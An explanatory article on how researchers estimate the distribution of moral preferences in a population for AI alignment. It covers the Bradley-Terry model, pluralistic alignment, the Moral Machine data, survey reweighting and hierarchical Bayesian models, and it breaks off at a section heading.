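# Estimating how moral preferences are distributed in a population, for AI alignment

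## What is a distribution of moral preferences, and why estimate one?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. People's values differ, including their views on right and wrong. A moral preference is a person's tendency to judge one action or outcome morally better than another, as shown by their answers to questions. A distribution of moral preferences describes which of these views exist in a population and what share of people holds each. Researchers estimate it from survey answers and from choices between pairs of options.

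### Whose values should a system follow?

Alignment researchers often say that AI should be aligned with "human values". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that no unified set of such values exists at a useful level of detail. People may agree on justice, fairness and welfare, but these are too broad to determine what a system should do in a particular case, so it has to rely on somebody's more specific values. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists candidates, including average opinion, expert judgement, democratic consensus, fundamental rights and the interests of the most vulnerable. These conflict with one another. For example, a system that follows majority opinion can impose heavy burdens on a minority, while a system that resists a common prejudice departs from what many people think.

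The most common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), treats real disagreement between annotators as error, though nobody decided that it should. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, to these picks, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that this procedure assumes one true reward behind everybody's picks and attributes the differences between them to noise.

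*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, but the students who needed the information lose a lot, and the reward model contains no information that they exist as a group.

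Something similar happens with real data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, asked roughly 1,000 people what a chatbot's response to a contested prompt should do or avoid. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the response should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context. The team also made a condensed version of the dataset, with at most four highly rated and mutually compatible criteria per prompt. That version includes neither of these criteria, so someone who saw only the condensed data would find a sensible, moderate set of instructions and no sign that people had disagreed.

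People can also support the same value but understand it differently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyzes a dataset linking people's profiles to their feedback on chatbots, reports that nearly everyone supports truthfulness but that people have different ideas of what makes a claim true.

A distribution of moral preferences shows how people disagree. It leaves open whether moral questions should be decided by counting how many people hold each view, and any weakness in the notion of preference also weakens the distribution. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

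### Utility, preference types and the Bradley-Terry rule

To describe how views vary, a researcher first needs a way to write down one person's view. The usual way is to use utility, a number for how good a person judges an outcome to be.

Take an invented case. A rescue boat can make one trip before a storm. It can fetch two adults from one raft or one child from another. Suppose people care about only two features of the outcome, the number of lives saved and whether a child is among them. A preference type is the list of weights that describes how much one person cares about each feature. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up, and the sum is the utility of the outcome for that person. Let the population contain two types:

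| Type | Share of population | Weight per life saved | Extra weight for a child | Utility of saving two adults | Utility of saving the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers-first | 70% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Child-first | 30% | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same construction for chatbot responses, with a population of human types whose weights come from an unknown distribution. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also represent each person by a list of numbers, but let those numbers change as people learn and influence one another. An estimate of the distribution therefore describes the population at a particular time.

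A pairwise comparison is a question that asks a person to choose between two options. People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the standard model predicts a probability instead of a fixed answer. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by two statisticians, the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

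P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If the two options have equal utility, the chance of choosing either is 50%. For a numbers-first person, saving the two adults has a utility 1 higher than the alternative, so the chance of choosing it is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. For a child-first person, its utility is 3 lower, and the chance falls to about 5%.

### Three quantities that share a name

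If everyone answers the rescue question once, 73% of the numbers-first people and 5% of the child-first people choose the adults. Weighted by group size, the total is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 53%. This 53 to 47 split is the answer distribution, the share of the population that gives each answer to one question. Opinion polls report answer distributions. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) gathered human judgements on 1,618 real moral dilemmas in this form, and found that language models reproduce the human pattern only where people largely agree.

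The population distribution is the share of the population that holds each preference type, here 70 to 30. It is more useful than the answer distribution because it can also be used to predict answers to questions nobody has asked. If there were three adults on the raft instead of two, about 65% of this population would choose the adults. Suppose everyone in a second population had the same type, with a weight of 1 per life and just under 0.9 extra for a child. That population would also split 53 to 47 on the original question, but about 75% of its members would choose three adults over the child. A researcher could not tell the two populations apart from the original poll alone.

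The third quantity is a density over outcomes that gives more weight to outcomes people regard more highly. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) studies densities of this kind for colours, spoken sentences, musical chords and faces. Participants' choices guide a sampling procedure that, in theory, visits each item in proportion to exp(γ × utility), where γ is larger when the choices are less noisy.

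The difference shows up in the rescue case if we add a third outcome, in which the boat brings back one adult and leaves the other behind. The population's average utilities are 2 for the two adults, 2.2 for the child and 1 for the single adult. With γ at 1, the density puts 39% of its weight on the two adults, 47% on the child and 14% on the single adult. The 14% isn't the share of people who would vote for the single adult, since neither type ranks that outcome first. With γ at 3, the weights become 35%, 63% and 2%, even though nobody's moral views have changed.

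The three quantities also point in different directions here. Most people are numbers-first and most answers favour the adults, but the density peaks at the child, because the child-first minority has much the stronger preference. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain why average choice probability and average utility can disagree like this: the Bradley-Terry curve is not a straight line. Once a person's chance of choosing the adults is down to 5%, an even stronger preference for the child can hardly lower it further, while the average utility goes on falling. (Averaging utilities presupposes that one unit means the same for both types, which is a large assumption.)

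### Noise inside a person and differences between people

The Bradley-Terry rule is a random utility model. Such models add a random term to each option's utility and assume that the person picks the option with the higher total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward-model training in these terms. Random terms that follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, produce the Bradley-Terry rule, while normally distributed terms produce the similar Thurstone-Mosteller model.

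The formula doesn't specify what its random term represents. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes two sources of randomness, since people may choose differently from one another when they face the same problem, and one person may choose differently on different occasions. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) notes that the same mathematics fits both, so the randomness can be in an individual's assessment or come from unobserved differences among the people in the sample.

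If 73% of respondents choose the two adults over the child, every respondent might lean towards the adults by one unit of utility and choose them 73% of the time. Alternatively, 73% might always choose the adults and 27% always choose the child. The first population has no moral disagreement and the second is firmly split, but one answer per person gives the same percentage for both. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish them, assuming people answer afresh, because only about 61% of the first population would repeat their answer, compared with everyone in the second.

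Repeat answers are scarce in practice. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. In real populations, answers also vary both because people differ and because their decisions are noisy. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models a person's preference as the population mean plus a personal deviation, then adds decision noise. It allows the noise to be correlated with the deviation, as it would be if, for example, people with unusual views also answered more erratically. How much a researcher can learn about a population's preferences from comparisons depends on what they assume about this noise.

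### Three ways for a system to reflect disagreement

A developer who knows how people disagree still has to decide what the system should do about it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three options. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

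If asked about the rescue boat, the first model would give the case for the adults and the case for the child. The second would choose the child if asked to reason like someone who puts children first. The third would choose the adults in about 53 of every 100 conversations.

Distributional pluralism is the only form defined by population shares, so it always requires an estimated distribution. Overton pluralism requires a list of views with enough support or evidence behind them, which is much less precise than a distribution. Steerable pluralism requires knowing what a perspective implies. If the perspective belongs to an actual group, such as the residents of one country, a proper test also requires that group's answer distribution.

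Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that matching shares has drawbacks. The model would often express a harmful opinion if many people held it, somebody has to pick the population, and many open-ended questions have no frequency data. They also found that standard alignment training tends to make models' answer distributions less like people's. On a set of international opinion questions, the distance between the answers of US respondents and those of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, rose from 0.37 before this training to 0.53 after it (zero would mean identical distributions).

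*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) has since added a second dimension to this scheme. It keeps the three objectives and crosses them with the human reference, meaning the people whose judgements define success. These can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Of the 70 works reviewed, 29 stated both an objective and an empirical reference clearly enough to place in the scheme. Some pursue several combinations, so there are 38 placements, with 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. These counts describe the works selected for the review, not the whole field.

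Their hypothetical example shows why the reference matters. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

### From questions to a decision

Conitzer and colleagues divide the practical work into questions about who gives feedback, in what format, and how to combine it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is a real example that covers all three. The company recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries. This group differs from the world's population, and survey statisticians try to correct for such differences by reweighting the answers so that each demographic group counts in proportion to its actual share. Participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts.

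Twenty answers are far too few to identify one person's preference type. Researchers who want the population distribution therefore fit a model that pools information across people, and compute the estimate with an algorithm such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples by a kind of random walk. Some researchers try to reduce the number of human answers they need by having language models predict them. With either approach, researchers have to check whether the data could determine the estimate, and whether the same people would give the same answers later. The last step needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one choice, ranking or policy.

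OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with those that a language model derived from the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. The mismatches were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company reviewed proposed changes to the document internally, adopting some, deferring others and declining the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The exercise focused on preferences that participants shared, and OpenAI left for future work the disagreements where, it says, no single default will satisfy everyone.

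## Whose judgements are collected, and how are samples corrected?

Researchers estimate a population's moral preferences from a sample of people's answers to specific questions. The sample is rarely representative of the population, and the questions limit what the answers can reveal. Both problems affect even the Moral Machine, a website that collected almost 40 million moral judgements.

### The Moral Machine

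Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016 to find out what people want a self-driving car to do when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

Each dilemma shows two pictures of a car whose brakes have failed. One group of characters dies if the car stays on course, and another dies if it swerves. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members from a cast of 20, which includes a doctor, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and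 a cat.

Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each feature, and the last is entirely random. The software also varies at random which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. After a session, visitors see how their choices compare with other people's and can fill in a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues used 492,921 of these surveys to compare demographic groups.

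### The average marginal component effect

The main results are average marginal component effects (AMCEs). An AMCE is the change in a group's probability of being spared when one of its features changes, averaged over the combinations of other features in the experiment. For age:

AMCE = Σ P(z) × [P(spared | young, z) − P(spared | old, z)]

Here z ranges over the combinations of other features, and P(z) is the weight of each combination. The AMCE for age is 0.49. Younger groups always faced older ones in these dilemmas, so the probabilities of sparing each add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones are similarly strong. The AMCE for staying on course instead of swerving is 0.06.

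Random assignment makes the AMCE a measure of cause and effect. In real accidents, features are correlated. If most of the young pedestrians had crossed legally and most of the old ones had not, an analyst could not tell whether people wanted to save the young for their age or for obeying the law. Because the software assigns features at random, the young and old groups differ, on average, only in age. The same kinds of visitors judge both groups, so a difference in how often they are spared must come from age or from chance, and with millions of decisions, chance hardly matters. The method needs no Bradley-Terry rule or other model of utility.

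Estimating the average marginal component effects (AMCEs) requires that answers don't depend on a dilemma's position in the session or on which picture is on the left. Awad and colleagues checked this by computing the AMCEs separately for each of the 13 positions and for each side of the screen, and found only small differences. They also had to allow for combinations that the software excluded. For example, passengers cannot jaywalk, so the comparison between passengers and pedestrians uses only dilemmas without crossing signals.

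An AMCE also depends on the mix of questions. Nearly all the age dilemmas compared younger characters with older ones. Awad and colleagues expect that if dilemmas between characters alike in the relevant trait had been as common as dilemmas between characters who differed in it, the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species would have been about half as large, even with no change in anyone's views.

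An AMCE also doesn't show how people differ. Like the percentages in the rescue-boat poll, the 74.5% could come from a population that agrees or from one that is firmly split. Researchers still compare models against these averages. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured how far 75 language model configurations were from the nine worldwide human AMCEs, and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by about 21%. A model could match all nine averages and still misrepresent every country, because worldwide averages contain no information about disagreement. Takemoto nevertheless credits the Moral Machine framework with capturing the plurality of human values.

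The format of the question can also distort the results. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed prohibiting any distinction by personal features such as age. A Moral Machine visitor who agreed could not say so directly, and could at best follow a rule such as always staying on course. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) report several studies that used a revised format, and conclude that the trolley-type questions had produced the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. If they are right, even a perfectly representative sample would have given the same misleading answer. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that respondents cannot choose a view that is missing from the options. A dataset can therefore include many kinds of people and still record a narrow range of opinions.

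### Volunteers and recruited panels

The Moral Machine's visitors heard about the site and chose to take part. Of those who gave their details, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues argue that the sample is close to the internet-connected, technically minded public that is likely to adopt self-driving cars early, but they also warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer. Adding more visitors of the same kind would reduce random error but not the selection bias.

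The alternative is to recruit people and record who they are. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this for feedback on chatbots in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to fill in a survey about themselves and then hold up to six conversations each with language models, some about their values or a controversial subject. Participants rated the responses on a sliding scale, and a pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's profile. Participants' answers varied widely when they were asked how important it was that a model reflect their own values, with an average of 54 out of 100.

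PRISM includes samples of at least 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. These samples were still somewhat skewed, and the researchers could correct only part of the skew. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of places. The full sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and all participants speak English.

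Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited far more people from just two countries. Their dataset, HUMAINE, has 23,404 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, in 22 overlapping groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant talked to two anonymous chatbots at once, for at least three turns, and then compared them on five criteria. (The researchers work for Prolific, the company through which both they and Kirk and colleagues found their participants.)

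Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, instead asked many questions, with few people answering each. They used a language model to turn statements from psychological questionnaires into situations in which somebody asks for advice. Human reviewers approved 2,262 of these situations, and ten other people then chose between two courses of action in each.

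| Dataset | People | Recruitment | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine (Awad and colleagues) | About 2.3 million | Visitors to a website | 39.61 million choices, about 17 per person |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 | Paid, with census-matched samples for two countries | 68,371 rated responses, about 46 per person |
| HUMAINE (Petrova and colleagues) | 23,404 | Paid, with quotas for 22 groups | 119,890 judgements, about 5 per person |
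| STAR (Taubenfeld and colleagues) | 10 per question | Annotators | 22,620 choices |

Ten people per question is enough to find situations where nearly everyone agrees, but too few to measure how a population divides. If a population is split exactly in half, ten randomly chosen members will still divide eight to two, or more unevenly, about 11% of the time, and Taubenfeld and colleagues count eight out of ten as high consensus. HUMAINE has large groups, but the typical participant compared only one pair of chatbots, which is very little evidence of that person's preference type.

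### Post-stratification

Statisticians call the reweighting of survey answers by demographic group post-stratification. It requires each group's true share of the population, which usually comes from a census. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 people say whether they approve of a car swerving into one person to avoid killing several:

| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight per person | Approve |
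|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 45% | 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56 | 60% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 55% | 0.55 / 0.20 = 2.75 | 30% |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the approval rate within each group, here 60% and 30%.
2. Look up each group's share of the population, here 45% and 55%.
3. Multiply each rate by its population share and add up: 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 30% = 43.5%.

The raw figure is 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 30% = 54%, so the correction turns a majority in favour into a majority against. It also makes the estimate less precise. Each older respondent now counts almost five times as much as a younger one, so the result depends heavily on only 200 people, and its standard error rises from about 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

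Wu and Bodhwani write the same sum for any number of groups and note that it is valid only if the groups don't overlap and together cover the whole population. For example, adding up "women", "Democrats" and "people over 55" would count some people three times and leave others out.

Awad and colleagues tried post-stratification on the American visitors who had completed the survey. They sorted these visitors into 300 cells, using six levels of age, two of gender, five of income and five of education, and compared each cell's share of visitors with its share in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. They left out the twenty cells that had no visitors, which covered less than 4% of the population. After they reweighted the rest, only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much.

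That result is reassuring about age, gender, income and education in one country. It follows from another finding, that moral preferences on the site differed little between demographic groups. When groups give similar answers, reweighting them cannot change the total much. Reweighting therefore tests only whether the measured characteristics matter, and visitors may have differed from other Americans in ways the survey did not measure.

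### Small cells

A survey of 1,000 people split into 300 cells has about three respondents per cell on average, so some cells can be empty and others nearly empty. If a cell has two respondents and both approve, simple post-stratification counts everybody in that part of the population as approving. Merging cells avoids this but loses the detail they were meant to capture.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification handles the problem by letting cells borrow information from one another. In the regression step, the statistician predicts the answer from a person's characteristics:

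log-odds of approval = a + b(age group) + c(gender) + d(income) + e(education)

The model treats the effects of the age groups as draws from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution's spread from the data. It does the same for income and education. With this method, called partial pooling, a group with few respondents gets an estimate close to the average, while a group with many gets one close to its own answers. The fitted equation then predicts an approval rate for every cell, including the empty ones, and the post-stratification step weights these predictions by the census counts.

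A simplified calculation shows the effect of pooling. Suppose the model uses other cells to predict a 40% approval rate for the cell with two respondents, both of whom approved, and gives this prediction as much weight as eight people's answers. The estimate becomes (2 + 0.4 × 8) / (2 + 8) = 52%, well below the raw 100%. If the cell had 200 respondents, of whom 120 approved, the estimate would be about 59%, close to the raw 60%.

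Petrova and colleagues apply this combination to preferences between chatbots. Their model gives each chatbot an overall skill level, with separate adjustments for the respondent's age group, ethnicity and politics. They weight the results to match American and British census data. Age mattered most. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. A model from Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

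This shows that the method works at scale on preference data, but it is only indirect evidence about moral preferences. Participants chose their own topics, and on the criterion closest to morality, "trust, ethics and safety", 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the overall winner. The additive adjustments also assume that age shifts the preferences of Democrats and Republicans by the same amount, and small cells contain too little data to correct much of the error if that is wrong. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers state such pooling assumptions, report the size of each cell, and check the method on questions that groups answer alike, where any differences it finds are spurious.

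### What weighting cannot repair

All these corrections assume that the people in a cell who answered resemble those in it who did not. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption because women who chose to play the Moral Machine may differ from women who did not.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that only a tenth of people over 40 would ever take part in such a survey, and that 30% of them approve, compared with 20% of the other nine tenths. The true approval rate among people over 40 is then 21%, and the true rate in the population is about 38.6% if the younger respondents are typical of their age group. Post-stratification still gives 43.5%. Nothing in the survey or the census would reveal the error, and a survey of a million people recruited in the same way would repeat it.

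Adding characteristics to the model helps only if they are related to both the decision to take part and the answers, and if their population totals are known. Interest in self-driving cars probably affects who visits a website about them, but censuses don't measure it. Recruiting people who wouldn't have volunteered is a more direct remedy, though paid online panels also consist of people who signed up.

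### Which questions to ask

How researchers sample questions also affects what they can learn. The Moral Machine's main dilemmas come from about 26 million possibilities. That breadth lets researchers average each feature's effect over many circumstances, but it spreads the answers very unevenly. The 14,000 or so distinct dilemmas about gender received over 400 decisions each on average, while the 21 million or so about the number of characters received less than one decision for every three dilemmas. For most dilemmas in the second group, researchers can't estimate an answer distribution. A visitor is also very unlikely to see the same dilemma twice, so the data contain almost no repeat answers from which to judge consistency.

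*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* instead uses a fixed set of questions from another part of the same website. All 70,000 participants answered the same three classic trolley problems, so the researchers could compare people and countries directly, but they could learn little about other situations from the answers.

Between these extremes, researchers can design the questions around a few chosen features. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies with American and Danish participants. The first two used a very simple dilemma, and later ones gradually added factors. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which fitted a model to about 14 Moral Machine choices per voter, describes a parallel study by Freedman and colleagues on who should receive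 a donated kidney. That study reduced patients to eight simplified types, which make only 28 pairs, few enough to cover completely, but the researchers had to decide in advance which facts about a patient were morally relevant.

In active learning, an algorithm uses earlier answers to choose the next question it can learn most from. A child-first person in the rescue-boat example values saving one child as much as saving five adults. If the algorithm starts with only a range of 1 to 16 for this number, it could ask the person to choose between the child and eight adults, then four, then six, roughly halving the range each time. Three questions narrow the range to between four and six, whereas a fixed list might need a dozen to get as close.

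Simple halving cannot recover when people make mistakes, because it never returns to a range it has ruled out. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, this person answers the first question in line with their own weights about 95% of the time, and the second and third about 73% of the time each, so all three answers are right in only about 51% of cases. The questions that look most informative are close to the point of indifference, where people answer least reliably.

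More careful algorithms keep a probability for every possible weight, so that later answers can correct an early mistake. They still depend on having the right model. If a person follows a rule that the model cannot express, such as never abandoning a child regardless of the numbers, the algorithm keeps choosing questions that would be informative only if the model were correct. The same happens if answers depend on the order of the questions. Randomly chosen questions waste more of people's time, but they cover cases where the model fails, so researchers have a chance to notice the failure. A sensible compromise is to choose some questions adaptively and reserve a random set for checking the model's predictions.

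Petrova and colleagues used adaptive selection to rank chatbots rather than to learn one person's preferences. Their algorithm favoured pairs whose result was hardest to predict, and ran a separate tournament for each of the 22 demographic groups. This reduces the number of comparisons between very unequal chatbots. However, strong chatbots tend to be compared with other strong ones, so their raw win rates are misleading and the ranking depends on the statistical model.

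### Choosing the population

Before weighting a sample, researchers must choose which population it should represent, and statistical methods can't make that choice for them. A company might choose its users, and a government its citizens. For a model used everywhere, the target might have to be the world's population. The choice could change the Moral Machine's results, because preferences differ between countries. For instance, the preference for sparing the young is much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in one made up largely of Latin American countries.

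Awad and colleagues discuss three ways to combine countries, and find each both defensible and open to criticism. An invented example shows how much can depend on it:

| Country | Share of answers | Share of world population | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 70% | 30% |

Without weighting, approval is 69%, and the countries where the survey was popular dominate. Weighting every country equally lowers approval to about 57%. Weighting countries by population lowers it to 41%, and the most populous country then largely decides the result.

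If every country gets equal weight, splitting one in two increases its influence, though nobody's opinion has changed. Wu and Bodhwani describe this effect for groups in general. The Moral Machine's list of 130 "countries" with enough respondents includes Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, each of which would count as much as India. Weighting by population avoids this but relies heavily on whoever answered in the largest countries, and in a poor country the people who find a website about self-driving cars may be especially unlike their neighbours.

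The people a system affects are often neither its users nor fellow citizens of its makers. A self-driving car can kill pedestrians who would never buy one, and low-income students had a stake in the hypothetical admissions assistant that was trained on its mostly wealthy customers. In the kidney study, 289 paid online workers judged how to rank patients, and patients had no special say. One can argue for that arrangement because a broader public may be more impartial than patients, who have an interest in the outcome. But if the reference population is the people affected, researchers usually have to recruit them directly. No census lists everyone a car might hit or an assistant might mislead, so researchers lack the population totals they would need to weight the answers.

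## How do a few answers per person become a population estimate?

Only two of the dilemmas in a Moral Machine session are designed to test age. A visitor who spares the younger group both times might put slightly more weight on youth or enormously more, and researchers can't tell which from two answers. They can learn more by analysing everyone's answers together. In a hierarchical model, each person's weights come from a group distribution, and researchers estimate the individuals and the group at the same time, so each person's estimate also depends on how the others answered.

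Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a model of this kind for the Moral Machine.

### From a dilemma to a probability

The model first describes each outcome of a dilemma with 24 numbers, which count the survivors of each kind and record circumstances such as the signal. A table of zeros and ones converts these numbers into 18 more abstract features, such as "old", "female" and "doctor". In the dilemma described earlier, swerving saves three elderly jaywalkers, so "old" has the value 3 for that outcome. Because elderly men and elderly women share this feature, an answer about one is also evidence about the other.

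Utility is a weighted sum of the features, and the probability of swerving follows the Bradley-Terry rule. Suppose a respondent has a weight of −0.2 for each old character, −0.1 for each person crossing illegally, 0.5 for each child and zero for the other features. The utility of swerving minus that of staying is 3 × (−0.2) + 3 × (−0.1) − 0.5 = −1.4, so the probability that the respondent swerves is 1/(1 + exp(1.4)), or about 20%.

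A plain weighted sum cannot express a view such as "jaywalking counts against adults but not against children" unless the researcher adds a feature for that combination. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) started with a basic choice model of Moral Machine data and added features until the model predicted people's answers about as well as a neural network, which can learn such combinations by itself. The basic model had therefore missed systematic patterns in people's judgements.

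A characteristic that never appears in the dilemmas cannot get a weight. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out that the Moral Machine left out race and ethnicity. They call the omission an ethical choice and say it makes the results a poor description of any culture in which racial bias is widespread. They do not object to the model as a summary of cultural preferences, but they deny that such a summary can show what is right.

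### From one person to the group

Each respondent i has a personal list of 18 weights, w(i). Kim and colleagues assume that these lists follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in 18 dimensions:

w(i) ~ Normal(m, Σ)

Here m is the list of the group's average weights, called the group norm. Σ is the covariance matrix, an 18-by-18 table. Its diagonal entries are variances, which measure how much members of the group disagree about each feature. The other entries measure how each pair of weights varies together. For example, people who care a lot about infants probably also care a lot about pregnant women. If the correlation between those two weights were 0.8 and a respondent's weight on infants were one standard deviation above average, the best guess for their weight on pregnancy would be 0.8 standard deviations above average, even if none of the dilemmas they answered had included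 a pregnant woman.

Together, m and Σ describe the population distribution, which is now a continuous cloud of types instead of the two in the rescue-boat example.

The posterior for all the unknowns is proportional to a product of four factors:

P(w, m, Σ | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | m, Σ) × P(m | Σ) × P(Σ)

The likelihood, P(answers | w), is the product of the probabilities of the answers people gave. The respondent above contributes 0.80 if they chose to stay on course and 0.20 if they chose to swerve. This factor favours weights that fit each person's own answers.

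P(w | m, Σ) measures how plausible each person's weights are for a member of the group. It is small for unusual weights, especially if the group seems to agree. It also connects the respondents, because without it the posterior would split into a separate problem for each person.

P(m | Σ) is the prior for the group's averages, which is what the researcher assumes about them before seeing any answers. Kim and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same covariance as the individuals. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary respondent who is indifferent to everything. The addition hardly matters with 99 real respondents, but with four it would pull the average a fifth of the way to zero, even if the real respondents' weights were known exactly.

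P(Σ) is the prior for the covariance matrix. Kim and colleagues use the LKJ distribution, named after the statisticians Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, with a setting that mildly favours weak correlations. The LKJ distribution covers only correlations, so the variances need their own prior, which the paper doesn't give. This omission matters for studying disagreement, because the variances measure how much people disagree.

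No simple formula gives this posterior, so researchers usually approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

Many studies use a much simpler hierarchical model. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed 132 people about 20 scenarios in which somebody could break a moral rule. Its model gives each participant one number, drawn from a normal distribution, that raises or lowers their chance of breaking the rule in every scenario. The model can therefore represent some people as more permissive overall than others, but it can't represent two equally permissive people who care about different things.

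### Tests on Moral Machine data

For example, Kim and colleagues fitted their model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen Danish respondents. The model has 1,971 unknown numbers: 1,782 individual weights (18 for each person), 18 group averages, and 171 distinct variances and covariances. There are therefore more unknowns than answers, and each answer is only a choice between two options. The results show a group norm and clear differences between individual Danes, but with so little data per person, the individual estimates depend heavily on the assumption that Danes' weights follow a normal distribution.

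A second test measured how well the model predicts answers it has not seen. The researchers took the first 13 answers of 10,000 respondents from the whole website. They then drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. For comparison, they did the same with three simpler models:

| Simpler model | Weights | What a comparison isolates |
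|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | One list for everybody, covering each character and circumstance | Against shared feature weights: the gain from abstract features |
| Shared feature weights | One list for everybody, covering the 18 abstract features | Against the hierarchical model: the gain from letting people differ |
| Separate individual weights | One list per person, estimated without using anyone else's answers | Against the hierarchical model: the gain from the group distribution |

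The hierarchical model's accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew. Both models with shared weights also improved, but the one with separate individual weights did not, because it fits each person's weights from that person's answers alone. Pooling therefore helps to predict individuals. The test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the group averages and how much from the correlations, since the hierarchical model adds both. Each sample also combined visitors from around the world into one group, so its "group norm" was not the norm of any particular society.

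Kim and colleagues also looked at response times, which they had not used to fit the model. Across 22,451 answers, American respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%. This suggests that the estimated utility differences are related to how hard people find a choice. Like the prediction test, though, it offers little evidence about whether the model has the right distribution of views across the population.

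### Why individual estimates have the wrong spread

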